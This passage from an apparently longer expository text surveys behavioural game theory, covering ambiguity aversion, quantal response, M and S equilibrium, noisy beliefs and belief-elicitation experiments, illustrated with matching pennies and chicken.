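So far each player has had a single probability in mind, but Ellsberg argued in 1961 that a sensible person may not. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) retells Ellsberg's best-known example. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black and the second that it is less likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both. People seem to avoid bets whose chances they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

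Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) modelled such a person as having a set of beliefs and judging each option by its lowest expected payoff across that set. Maximin play is the extreme case, in which the set contains every possible belief. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Players' Ambiguities on External Factors* (2015) describes how Peter Klibanoff and Kin Chung Lo applied this idea to games by giving players sets of beliefs about what their opponents would do.

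Suppose that in matching pennies Row thinks the chance of Column showing Heads is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95. Heads has its lowest average payoff, 0.7, when that chance is 0.7. Tails has its lowest, 0.25, when the chance is 0.95. Row's maximin mix, which plays Heads five times in six, pays about 0.83 on average at every belief in the range. Mixing now has a strictly better worst case than either action, because the two actions do badly in opposite cases and the mix protects against both.

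This gives Row a reason to mix, but not in the equilibrium proportion. A cautious Column whose range of beliefs includes probabilities above and below 1/6 chooses the equilibrium mix, because it is also Column's maximin mix.

In chicken, caution gives a driver no reason to mix. Going straight and swerving both have lower expected payoffs when the other driver is more likely to go straight, so the same belief is the worst case for both choices, and a cautious driver acts on it. If Row thinks the chance of Column going straight is between 0.7 and 0.85, the worst-case expected payoff is 0.9 for going straight and 1.15 for swerving, so Row swerves. With a single belief in the middle of that range, Row would go straight. Two cautious drivers with wide enough ranges will therefore both swerve.

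Mixing also can't help if one of the actions has a fixed payoff, because it then has nothing to protect against. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) uses this fact to show that when one action is safe in this way, the paper's pure equilibria remain equilibria even if ambiguity-averse players can randomise.

Even when mixing helps, it is hard to carry out. Suppose the cautious Row in matching pennies rolls a die to decide, and the roll selects Tails. Tails is worth only 0.25 in the worst case and Heads 0.7, so Row now wants to ignore the die. The mixture is better only if Row judges it before the roll and then keeps to the result. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) describes a related problem in games with several moves. Picking a complete plan at random in advance is equivalent to randomising at each move for players who have a single belief and remember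 their earlier moves, but the two can differ for players who judge by the worst case.

Formenti considers players who go further and doubt whether any of the beliefs they have thought of is correct. They play repeatedly in large populations, see only part of what their opponents do, and allow for errors even around a belief that happens to be true. He shows that some of the actions used in a mixed Nash equilibrium may then not be best replies. Suppose each Row in matching pennies picks a single action and knows that Column has shown Heads 5/6 of the time, but allows for that figure being wrong by up to 0.02. The worst-case payoff is 0.81 from Heads and 0.73 from Tails, because the payoff from Tails changes five times as fast with Column's frequency of Heads as the payoff from Heads does. Every Row therefore shows Heads, even though their central estimate is correct.

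In Formenti's alternative, robust Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses must remain a best reply after such an allowance for error. If both players in the matching-pennies game allow for an error of 0.02, Column shows Heads 82% of the time and Row shows Heads 18% of the time, compared with 83.3% and 16.7% in the ordinary equilibrium.

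## Beliefs that support imperfect choices: quantal response, M equilibrium and S equilibrium

Formenti's players allow for errors in their beliefs, but then choose exactly the best action. Exact best replies make a mixed equilibrium fragile. In matching pennies, Row switches from Tails at p = 0.83 to Heads at p = 0.84, although the two actions' payoffs differ by only 0.02 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. People are unlikely to respond so sharply to such small differences. If they sometimes choose the slightly worse action, their behaviour changes gradually with their beliefs, so a small error in belief has only a small effect.

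### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a theory of games on this idea. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they have correct beliefs about how often their opponents choose each action, mistakes included. In the most common version, the logit form, the probability of choosing an action is

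e^(λ × the action's expected payoff) / (the sum of this expression over all the player's actions).

The number λ measures how precisely a player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ rises, the player comes closer to always choosing the best action. With λ = 2, Row shows Heads 49% of the time at p = 0.83 and 52% at p = 0.84, instead of switching suddenly from Tails to Heads. Row makes fewer mistakes when the difference in payoffs is larger. At p = 1/2, where Tails is better by 2, Row shows Heads less than 2% of the time.

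In matching pennies, Tails is better for Row by 5 − 6p and for Column by 6q − 1. With correct beliefs, the two probabilities of Heads must satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(5 − 6p))) and p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(6q − 1))).

These equations have no neat solution, but we can solve them numerically for any λ.

| λ | Row shows Heads (q) | Column shows Heads (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 44% |
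| 0.5 | 24% | 45% |
| 1 | 14% | 54% |
| 2 | 11% | 66% |
| 5 | 13% | 77% |
| 20 | 15% | 82% |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 16.7% | 83.3% |

When λ is small, both players show Tails more often than Heads, because each can win 5 with Tails. As λ rises, Row shows Heads less often, and at about λ = 0.8 Row's rate of Heads falls below 1/6. From then on, Heads gives Column a higher expected payoff than Tails, so Column mostly shows Heads. Column has reason to do this only while Row's rate is below 1/6, so that rate approaches the Nash equilibrium from below.

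*To QRE or not to QRE?* (Smith, 2025) describes the original version of the theory, in which each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and then picks the action that looks best. The error may come from a miscalculation or from unclear information about the payoffs. This version is very close to Harsanyi's purification. In his game with private extra payoffs of up to 1, Row shows Heads 10% of the time and Column 70%, which is a quantal response equilibrium with a different pattern of errors. Harsanyi let the extra payoffs shrink to zero to justify the mixed equilibrium, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the size of the errors from experiments.

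Shrinking the errors, by raising λ, can also select an equilibrium. In chicken, Row goes straight 54% of the time and Column 65% when λ is 0.2. At λ = 0.5 the rates are 45% and 88%, and at λ = 1 they are 27% and 99.6%. Row's threshold is lower than Column's, so Row is the first to do better by swerving, and play moves towards the pure equilibrium in which Row swerves and Column goes straight. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit form selects a single Nash equilibrium in this way in almost all games. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which one it selects in coordination games.

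### How mistakes produce the own-payoff effect

In Ochs's version of matching pennies, Row chose Top more than half the time when Top had the larger prize, X, although the mixed equilibrium predicts exactly half. Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of this departure when X is above 1. If Column chose Left at least half the time, Top would be better for Row, so Row would choose it more than half the time. Right would then be better for Column, so Column would choose Left less than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Column must therefore choose Left less than half the time. That happens only if Right pays Column more, which requires Row to choose Top more than half the time.

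In the mixed equilibrium, Column chooses Right more often than Left despite being indifferent between them. Quantal responders split evenly when they are indifferent, so they favour Right only if it has a higher expected payoff. Row gives it one by choosing Top more often than in the mixed equilibrium.

The sizes are harder to predict. With X = 4 and λ = 1, the logit form predicts Top 72% of the time and Left 39%. Over the first 48 rounds of Ochs's experiment, the averages were about 57% and 35%. These averages imply a λ of about 0.4 for Row and about 4.3 for Column. It would be odd if Column players were more than ten times as precise as Row players in the same experiment.

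Risk aversion is a better explanation. If Row values money by its square root, a prize of 4 is worth only twice as much as a prize of 1, and Row's average implies a λ of about 4.7, close to Column's. With a λ of 4.5 for both players, the model predicts 57% and 35%. Matching two averages from a single game is not a demanding test, but the example shows why Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found that adding risk aversion to a model of mistakes improved its fit.

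### The demand for correct beliefs

Quantal response equilibrium allows players to choose imperfectly but, like Nash equilibrium, requires their beliefs to be correct. Goeree and Louis argue that it needs more accurate beliefs to support it than Nash equilibrium does. In the game where Down is dominant for Row and Right for Column, every belief supports the Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, Row mistakenly chooses Up 24% of the time and Column mistakenly chooses Left 7% of the time. If Row instead thought Column equally likely to choose either, Row would choose Up only 12% of the time. Down is better under both beliefs, but the logit equilibrium holds only if Row's belief is exactly right.

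Goeree and Louis also think it inconsistent to assume that players make mistakes yet can solve equations that even perfectly rational players could solve only approximately. This objection is weaker, because players could learn the frequencies from experience without solving the equations, as in Osborne's account of Nash equilibrium. The assumption that everyone holds the same exact belief is harder to defend.

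In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer relax the theory in two ways. In one version, players differ in λ but have correct beliefs about how it varies. In the other, they underestimate how precisely others respond to payoffs. For example, in matching pennies, a Row with λ = 2 who wrongly thinks that Column chooses at random shows Heads 2% of the time, compared with 11% in the ordinary equilibrium.

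### Five theories in twelve games

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games*, compared quantal response equilibrium with four other theories. They used 12 two-by-two games in which the only equilibrium is mixed. In six of them, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. Each of 108 groups of eight people played one game for 200 rounds with changing opponents.

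The theories differ in what players respond to. In action-sampling equilibrium, each player looks at a few of the opponents' past choices and plays a best reply to that sample. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player tries both actions a few times and picks the one that gave the higher payoff. In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels an impulse towards it equal to the payoff missed, and the average impulses in the two directions are equal. This theory counts losses double, measuring them from the payoff a player can guarantee with a single action. In the running matching-pennies game that payoff is 0, so there are no losses.

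The table applies each theory to the running game, with small samples to keep the arithmetic short.

| Theory | Row shows Heads | Column shows Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 17% | 83% |
| Quantal response, logit with λ = 1 | 14% | 54% |
| Action sampling, five observations | 9% | 62% |
| Payoff sampling, one trial of each action | 38% | 50% |
| Impulse balance | 17% | 50% |

With five observations, for instance, Row shows Heads only if Column played Heads in all five, so q = p⁵. Column shows Heads only if Row played Heads in none of the five, so p = (1 − q)⁵. Solving the two equations together gives the rates in the table.

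Selten and Chmura originally ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash. Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data in a 2011 comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, and corrected some errors. They found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst and that the other four theories did about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance owed its success in other experiments to counting losses twice, because the other three theories outperformed it once they too included loss aversion.

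Selten, Chmura and Goerg (*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, 2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four theories were tied. With a different statistical test, both sampling theories did better than quantal response over all the games, and impulse balance did better than quantal response in the games where the total payoff varied. No comparison favoured quantal response. They conceded that the test did not separate the four theories strongly. They also pointed out that the argument about losses relied on one matching-pennies game, and that adding loss aversion to the two sampling theories worsened their fit to the 12 original games.

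Their best argument is that impulse balance has no parameter to estimate, while quantal response and the sampling theories each have one that researchers fit to the data. Across the sets of experiments that Brunner and colleagues analysed, estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, and the estimated number of observations in action sampling from 1 to 12. A theory whose parameter varies this much can fit one experiment well without helping much to predict the next. Some of the variation in λ may reflect the units, since multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect on logit choices as multiplying λ by ten. But units can't explain an estimate of 0, which means that people chose at random.

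The contest is also a poor guide to how people think, because different accounts of their thinking can make the same prediction. In the running game, impulse balance makes the same prediction as the Luce version of quantal response, in which players choose each action in proportion to its expected payoff. As Smith explains, multiplying every payoff by the same factor changes choices only in the logit version, while adding a constant to every payoff changes them only in the Luce version. If we add 10 to every payoff in the running game, Row shows Heads 45% of the time in the Luce version instead of 17%, because the difference between the two actions' expected payoffs is now small relative to the payoffs themselves.

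### Can quantal response equilibrium fit anything?

A more serious problem is that a good fit alone is no evidence for quantal response equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the theory can account for any pattern of choices in any game if the form of the errors is unrestricted.

Smith sets out the proof for two actions. Suppose Row believes p = 1/2, so that Tails is better by 2, and we want Row to show Heads 90% of the time. Let Row make no error about Tails, but overestimate Heads by 3 with probability 0.9 and underestimate it by 27 with probability 0.1. Row's average error is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 27 = 0, but Heads looks better than Tails 90% of the time, so Row chooses it that often. The same method works for any other percentage.

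Requiring the errors for both actions to have the same distribution doesn't help if the errors can be related. Suppose the error about Tails is uniformly distributed between −10.5 and 10.5, and the error about Heads is 2.1 higher, with values above 10.5 wrapping around to start again from −10.5. Both errors then have the same distribution with an average of zero, yet Heads looks better 90% of the time.

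Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded to an earlier version of this criticism by placing conditions directly on choices instead of on errors. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has some chance of being chosen, choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, and an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises. The fourth and most important condition, monotonicity, is that an action with a higher expected payoff is always more likely than one with a lower expected payoff. The logit form meets all four conditions. Monotonicity rules out both examples, because a Row who thinks Tails is better must show Tails more than half the time.

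The answer keeps the theory from being empty, but fitting a curve with a well-chosen λ is only weak evidence for it. Choices that violate monotonicity would count against every regular version. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests the theory without assuming a particular error distribution. If a player's errors have the same distribution in two games with two actions each, the player shouldn't choose an action less often in the game where its expected advantage is greater. In experiments with several matching-pennies games, the paper rejects the theory for the players as a group, but fails to reject it for more than half of them individually.

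### M equilibrium

Monotonicity is about the order of payoffs, so we can ask what follows from order alone. Goeree and Louis do this in M equilibrium, which consists of a set of choices and a set of beliefs instead of a single point. It has two conditions:

- Players' choice probabilities have the same order as the expected payoffs given their beliefs.
- Players' beliefs put their actions in the same order of expected payoff as the opponents' actual choices do.

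An M equilibrium pairs the largest sets of choices and beliefs that meet both conditions. Beliefs can be wrong, and players can disagree, as long as their errors don't change how they rank the actions. With two actions, each player chooses the actually better action more than half the time and has a belief that makes that action look better.

In matching pennies, Heads is truly better for Row when p is above 5/6, and for Column when q is below 1/6. Row can't mostly show Heads, because q would then be above 1/2, which makes Tails better for Column and puts p below 1/2, whereas Row should mostly show Heads only if p is above 5/6. Row must therefore mostly show Tails. If Column also mostly shows Tails, p is at most 1/2, and q must be at least 1/6 for Tails to be better for Column. If Column mostly shows Heads, p is at least 1/2 and q must be at most 1/6, but p can't exceed 5/6 because Tails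 must be better for Row.

In chicken, going straight is better for Row when p is below 4/5 and for Column when q is below 8/9. Both drivers can mostly go straight, as long as neither does so at a rate above the other's threshold. One driver can also mostly go straight while the other mostly swerves. They can't both mostly swerve, because each would then do better by going straight.

| Most frequent choices | Actual choices | Share of all choices | Supporting beliefs | Share of all beliefs |
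|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Matching pennies:* both Tails | p from 0 to 1/2, q from 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/6 | p ≤ 5/6, q ≥ 1/6 | 25/36 |
| *Matching pennies:* Row Tails, Column Heads | p from 1/2 to 5/6, q from 0 to 1/6 | 1/18 | p ≤ 5/6, q ≤ 1/6 | 5/36 |
| *Chicken:* both Straight | p from 1/2 to 4/5, q from 1/2 to 8/9 | 7/60 | p ≤ 4/5, q ≤ 8/9 | 32/45 |
| *Chicken:* Row Swerve, Column Straight | p from 4/5 to 1, q from 0 to 1/2 | 1/10 | p ≥ 4/5, q ≤ 8/9 | 8/45 |
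| *Chicken:* Row Straight, Column Swerve | p from 0 to 1/2, q from 8/9 to 1 | 1/18 | p ≤ 4/5, q ≥ 8/9 | 4/45 |

In chicken, the largest belief set leads both drivers to go straight, which is not a Nash equilibrium. But going straight is the better action for both if Column swerves by mistake at least one time in five and Row at least one time in nine. The drivers then crash between 25% and 71% of the time. In matching pennies, mistakes also make it possible for both players to keep favouring Tails.

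The choice sets also complete the answer to Haile and colleagues. When beliefs are correct, the two conditions reduce to monotonicity, so every regular quantal response equilibrium lies in one of these sets. Goeree and Louis show that the regular versions together fill the sets. In the earlier table for matching pennies, the logit equilibria with λ up to 0.5 belong to the set where both players favour Tails, and those with λ of 1 or more belong to the other. The equilibria pass from one set to the other at p = 1/2 and q = 1/6, where the sets touch. Together the two sets cover only 2/9 of the possible choices, so choices in the remaining 7/9 would contradict every regular version.

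The choice sets in M equilibrium shrink quickly in larger games. A player's K actions can be ordered in K! ways, and an M equilibrium normally allows only one order for each player. A single choice set can therefore fill at most 1/4 of the space in a two-by-two game and 1/36 in a three-by-three game, though the belief sets have no such limit.

M equilibrium fits the data on own-payoff effects well. In Ochs's design with a large prize for Top, the only M equilibrium is a set in which Row chooses Top at least half the time and Column chooses Left between 1/(1 + X) and half the time. The averages of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games lie inside the corresponding sets, and so do Goeree and Holt's results for both of their uneven games. But the theory fails in the game with a safe and a risky action for each player. Column chose the safe action 65% of the time, although against Row's actual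 choices the safe action earned about 181 cents on average and the risky action about 201. Like quantal response equilibrium, M equilibrium has to include risk aversion to explain this.

### Beliefs that don't need to improve

Goeree and Louis use the same idea to add beliefs to Nash equilibrium. A belief-augmented Nash equilibrium pairs a Nash equilibrium with all the beliefs that lead to the same best replies as correct beliefs. In chicken, each of the two pure equilibria has its rectangle of beliefs in the table above, and the mixed equilibrium has a single point. These rectangles cover 12/45 of the belief square, compared with 44/45 for the M equilibria, which also include the large rectangle where both drivers go straight.

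To see how the two ideas are related, suppose each player picks the better action with a fixed probability, however much better it is. Goeree and Louis call this rule μ equilibrium. If the probability is 75% for both drivers, both go straight 75% of the time. If it is 85%, Column goes straight too often for Row to do the same, so Row swerves 85% of the time and Column goes straight 85% of the time. Above 8/9, there are two more equilibria, one in which Row usually wins and the mixed Nash equilibrium. As the probability approaches 100%, these three become the belief-augmented Nash equilibria. By letting the probability differ between players, Goeree and Louis can reach any point inside the M sets.

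The argument for allowing wrong beliefs is that players have no reason to correct a belief if doing so wouldn't change what they choose. This holds fully when choices depend only on which action is better, as in μ equilibrium. It is weaker when larger differences between the actions lead to fewer mistakes, because a belief can then rank the actions correctly and still change how often a player chooses each one. Suppose Column goes straight 75% of the time and Row thinks the rate is only 10%. Going straight is better for Row at both rates, so M equilibrium allows Row's belief. But the expected advantage of going straight is 3.5 at the mistaken belief and only 0.25 at the correct one. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, Row would go straight 97% of the time with the mistaken belief and 56% with the correct one. If Row goes straight 97% of the time, Column should swerve, and the players leave the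 M equilibrium.

### S equilibrium

Goeree and García-Pola give examples of other problems with M equilibrium. Its choice sets can be far too large. If one action pays $10 and the other pays nothing, nearly everyone will take the $10, but M equilibrium allows any probability of taking it from one half to one. The sets can also be too small, as in the following symmetric game, where each number is a player's own payoff.

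| Own choice | Other: R | Other: B | Other: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| **B** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Y** | 20 | 40 | 100 |

However we rank R, B and Y by how often people choose them, their expected payoffs rank differently, so in the only symmetric M equilibrium everyone chooses each action a third of the time. In the experiment, people chose R 14% of the time, B 38% and Y 48%. Y was the best action against those choices, but R was second best and people chose it least, so their choices violate M equilibrium.

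S equilibrium therefore concerns only the best action. It has a parameter, ε, between 0 and 1. Any action that is not the best reply to actual play must be chosen less than ε times as often as the most frequent action. The action that is best given players' beliefs must also be best given actual play. With two actions, players choose the worse one with a probability below ε/(1 + ε), which is 1/3 when ε is 1/2 and 1/2 when ε is 1. Smaller values of ε make the predictions more precise.

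In the chain-store game, for example, fighting is a mistake for the incumbent whenever entry is possible, and the chance of a fight must exceed 1/3 to keep the entrant out. When ε is below 1/2, the incumbent fights too rarely for that, so the entrant usually comes in. When ε is above 1/2, the incumbent may fight by mistake often enough to keep the entrant out, and a second S equilibrium appears.

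Goeree and García-Pola tested the theory on 13 games with three actions per player, ten for two players and three for three players. They scored it with a measure Selten proposed in 1991, which is the share of results a theory predicts correctly minus the share of the space it allows, so a theory that allows everything scores zero.

| Theory | Results inside the prediction | Share of the space allowed | Score |
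|---|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium, with ε = 0.167 | 58% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Regular quantal response equilibrium | 59% | 21% | 0.38 |
| Level-k | 42% | 12% | 0.30 |

In level-k, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level makes a best reply to the level just below. S equilibrium is about as accurate as quantal response equilibrium while allowing a quarter as many outcomes.

In one of the 13 games, requiring correct beliefs prevents regular quantal response equilibrium from explaining the most common choice. Against R, B and Y in turn, R yields 100, 80 and 10, B yields 100, 100 and 20, and Y yields 80, 100 and 40. In a regular equilibrium, R is worse than B. If B is the most frequent choice, R is also worse than Y, so players must choose R less often than Y. But B is better than Y only if R is more frequent than Y. Players with correct beliefs should therefore choose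 Y more often than B, which contradicts the assumption that B is most frequent. In the experiment, 88% of choices were B. A player who thought R slightly more likely than Y would have had good reason to choose B.

The comparison deserves some caution, partly because Goeree and García-Pola chose ε to maximise the score on the same data. They also fitted the theories to some of the games and predicted the others, and S equilibrium did better than the logit and level-k models in nearly every comparison. But those models make point predictions, while S equilibrium fits perfectly if the data fall anywhere in its set, so the measure that subtracts the size of the set is fairer. When Goeree and García-Pola estimated ε separately for each game, it ranged from 0.06 to 1, much as λ varied in the earlier contest.

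The pooled value also works poorly for matching pennies. With two actions, ε = 0.167 means that each player chooses the worse action less than one time in seven. In the running game, both M sets require mistakes at least one time in six, so only the mixed equilibrium remains, and a single belief supports it. In Ochs's game with X = 4, the average choices are included only if ε is above 0.75. The set of supporting beliefs is large in these games only if players make mistakes often.

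### Errors in beliefs instead of choices

Players might also choose the best action given their beliefs, while the beliefs themselves vary at random. In random belief equilibrium, which James Friedman and Claudio Mezzetti introduced in 2005, beliefs are scattered around a central profile, and players' best replies to them must match that profile on average. Smith describes a more recent version, Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium of 2022. It mainly requires that players are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the probability of an opponent's action, and that their estimates tend to rise when the true probability rises.

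In matching pennies, Row shows Heads whenever Row's belief about p is above 5/6. If the true p is below 5/6, more than half of Row's possible beliefs are too, so Row mostly shows Tails. If the true p is above 5/6, Row mostly shows Heads. Likewise, Column mostly shows Heads when the true q is below 1/6. Monotonicity imposes the same restrictions, so noisy beliefs can't produce choices outside the two M choice sets. For example, if beliefs vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 in their log odds, Row shows Heads 13% of the time and Column 62%. We therefore can't tell from choices in this game alone whether players have noisy beliefs or make mistakes in acting on accurate ones.

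Other games can separate noisy beliefs from logit choice. If an action is dominant, players with noisy beliefs always choose it, while logit players sometimes choose the dominated action. Multiplying all payoffs by four makes logit players more precise, but it has no effect on players with noisy beliefs because it doesn't move any threshold. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little difference when they multiplied one player's payoffs by four, which favours noisy beliefs. But people sometimes choose dominated actions, so noisy beliefs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

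Some newer theories allow for errors in both choices and beliefs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives the logit rule from the mathematics economists use to describe people who doubt their own probabilities. Its robust logit quantal response equilibrium combines logit choices with beliefs that players deliberately distort to guard against being wrong. In equilibrium, each player's belief depends on the difference in expected payoffs that the opponent's logit choices produce.

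Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, keep players' beliefs about opponents accurate but make players unsure how the errors in their payoffs from different actions are related. For example, a shopkeeper who has tried several prices may know how much profit varies at each price, but not whether a bad week at one price would have been a good week at another. Gui and Taşkesen assume that players are optimistic and suppose that when some actions turn out badly, another is likely to turn out well.

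This can avoid a known weakness of the logit form. Suppose Row in matching pennies has a λ of 1 and believes p = 1/2, and we add a second button that also shows Tails. The logit probability of Heads falls from 12% to 6%, even though Row has no new option. In simulations, the optimistic model captures effects of duplicate actions that the logit form misses. But it also has the problem Haile and colleagues found, because it can fit any choices if the possible errors are unrestricted. Gui and Taşkesen restore testable predictions by fixing the distribution of each action's error and leaving open only how the errors vary together.

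## What people say they believe, and whether their choices fit

Experimenters can test directly whether players go wrong in their beliefs or in their choices by asking them what they expect the opponent to do. They can then check whether each choice was a best reply to the stated belief, and whether the belief was right.

### Paying for honest answers

Experimenters usually pay for accuracy so that people take the question seriously, but a poorly designed payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose players earned a cent for each percentage point they assigned to the action their opponent then took. A player who thought Heads was 70% likely would earn the most on average by reporting 100%.

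Goeree and Louis used a slider that avoids this. One end stands for certainty that the opponent will choose one action, and the other end for certainty of the other action. The player marks a point, and the computer then picks two points at random. The player wins a fixed prize if their mark is closer to the end matching the opponent's actual choice than at least one of the random points is. Suppose the player believes the chance of Heads is p but reports r. If the opponent shows Heads, both random points are closer with probability (1 − r)², so the player wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)². If the opponent shows Tails, the player wins with probability 1 − r². The overall chance of winning is

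p(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it disappears when r equals p. A player with a belief of 70% wins 79% of the time by reporting 70%, and 70% of the time by reporting 100%. The prize is fixed, so the player cares only about the chance of winning it, and risk aversion makes no difference. Economists call this a binarized scoring rule. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, trace it to 1961 and credit Hossain and Okui with popularizing it in 2013.

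Small errors cost very little under this rule. A report that is off by 10 points lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. Goeree and Louis reproduce instructions in *Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium* that set the prize at 60 points, worth 24 euro cents, so an error of 20 points on a single slider costs about one cent. Explaining the rule can also make reports less accurate. Pęski and Stewart describe a 2022 experiment in which Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson got more accurate beliefs by telling people that honesty would maximise their expected payment than by setting out the payments in full.

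### Does asking change how people play?

Paying for beliefs gives players a second source of income, which can affect how they play. In the running matching-pennies game, a Row who shows Tails gets nothing if Column shows Heads. Row can insure against that by overstating the chance of Heads. Blanco and colleagues (2010) found that people insure themselves this way in some problems. Goeree and Louis prevented it by paying for either the game or the belief, chosen at random. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) noted that players might also settle on predictable choices to earn more from guessing.

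Pęski and Stewart study questions about a player's own choice, where random payment is not enough. Suppose someone taking a multiple-choice test can rule out one of five answers but has no idea which of the other four is right. With the slider rule, guessing among the four and stating 25% confidence wins the belief prize 81% of the time. Choosing the answer they know to be wrong and stating 0% wins it for certain. If the belief prize is more than a third larger than the reward for a right answer, the wrong answer pays better on average. Pęski and Stewart prove that researchers can always find a payment rule that avoids this when they ask about the payoff the person expects. On a single test question, asking for the chance of being right is equivalent to asking for the expected payoff, so a different rule solves the problem. But no rule works for asking test-takers how likely their total score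 is to exceed a given mark.

In a game with simultaneous moves, a player's choice doesn't affect what the opponent does, so random payment is enough for questions about the opponent. The theorem matters more when experimenters ask about the chosen action. For example, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) elicited the sure amount that players considered as good as playing the game with their chosen action.

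Asking people about their beliefs can make them think more, even with a perfect payment rule. Rutström and Wilcox (2009) compared paid and unpaid belief questions in a repeated game and found that paying for beliefs changed how people played. Pęski and Stewart suggest that the cause may have been the extra thought more than any distorted incentive. If so, experiments with belief questions may overstate how strategically people play when nobody asks.

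### Five versions of one game

Goeree and Louis asked for beliefs in five versions of matching pennies, starting with this one.

| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
| **Row: Tails** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Row always gains 10 by matching, so Row's threshold is p = 1/2. Column gains 50 from Tails if Row shows Heads and 10 from Heads if Row shows Tails, so Column's threshold is q = 1/6. Each later version adds 40 to two of one player's payoffs without changing the thresholds, so all five games have the same equilibrium, p = 1/2 and q = 1/6. People played in groups of 16. They played each game for eight rounds, with a new opponent every round, and saw the opponent's choice after each round.

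| Game | Change from the game before | Row's best replies to stated beliefs | Column's best replies to stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 61% | 75% |
| 2 | Row gets 40 more if Column shows Heads | 56% | 73% |
| 3 | Column gets 40 more if Row shows Heads | 55% | 66% |
| 4 | Column gets 40 more if Row shows Tails | 60% | 72% |
| 5 | Row gets 40 more if Column shows Tails | 58% | 75% |

The added amounts should have made no difference, but average choices differed significantly in seven of the ten pairs of games, and average beliefs in eight. In every game, average beliefs were far from average choices, and people in the same role held different beliefs.

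Games 1 and 5 are an exception. Game 5 is game 1 with 40 added to every payoff, and neither choices nor beliefs differed significantly between the two. Players seem to have responded to additions that made the table uneven. They may have done so out of concern for the other player, since Column can give Row an extra 40 in game 2 by showing Heads, while nobody can make such a gift in games 1 and 5. But Column can make the same gift in game 4, and choices in games 2 and 4 differed strongly, so simple generosity can't fully explain the choices.

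Players chose a best reply to their own stated belief 65% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Row did so 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance, but Row had little to gain. If Row thinks Heads is 60% likely, the better action is worth only 2 points more, which is less than a cent. Column chose a best reply 72% of the time and had more to gain. At q = 1/2, Tails is better for Column by 20 points.

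These results count against every theory that predicts the same choices in all five games, including Nash equilibrium, logit quantal response equilibrium and the usual form of level-k. Some variants can allow for the differences: the Luce version of quantal response predicts that adding a constant to the payoffs can change choices, and a level-k theory could assume that level-0 players are drawn to large numbers. But beliefs didn't match choices, so any quantal response equilibrium that assumes correct beliefs still fails.

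Goeree and Louis present the results as a success for M equilibrium, since average choices and beliefs fell inside its sets in all five games. The theory could have failed this test, because in these games it requires both players to favour Tails and Row to show Heads at least one time in six, which allows only 1/6 of the possible choices. The test of beliefs was weaker, since the theory allows 5/12 of the possible beliefs. But M equilibrium makes the same prediction for all five games. It is compatible with the differences between them only because its sets are large enough to contain them, and it doesn't explain why people expected different behaviour in game 3 than in game 1.

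### Changing one payoff

In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) varied a payoff that should affect Row's choice. They used the same form of matching pennies as Ochs, with payoffs as percentage chances of winning $10 to reduce the effect of risk aversion. Row gets X when the players choose Top and Left, and 20 when they choose Bottom and Right. Column gets 20 in the other two cells. X was 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. Row's threshold is a probability of 20/(20 + X) that Column will choose Left, which ranges from 20% to 95%. Column's threshold is always 50%.

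In the main part of the experiment, 110 people first played each of the six games twice, mixed in with other games, without any mention of beliefs. They then played each game five more times. Each time, they stated how likely a randomly chosen player from the first stage was to have chosen each action, and made their own choice against such a player. They received no feedback until the end, so they learned nothing new between answers. Another 54 people played without belief questions. Friedman and Ward compared the two groups and found that asking for beliefs had a small but significant effect on choices.

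Each person stated a belief about the same game five times, and the gap between their highest and lowest answers averaged 25 percentage points for Row players and 21 for Column players. People's choices changed along with their stated beliefs, so these differences were not just due to carelessness. When a person's belief rose by one percentage point, the probability of the choice it favoured typically rose by about half a point.

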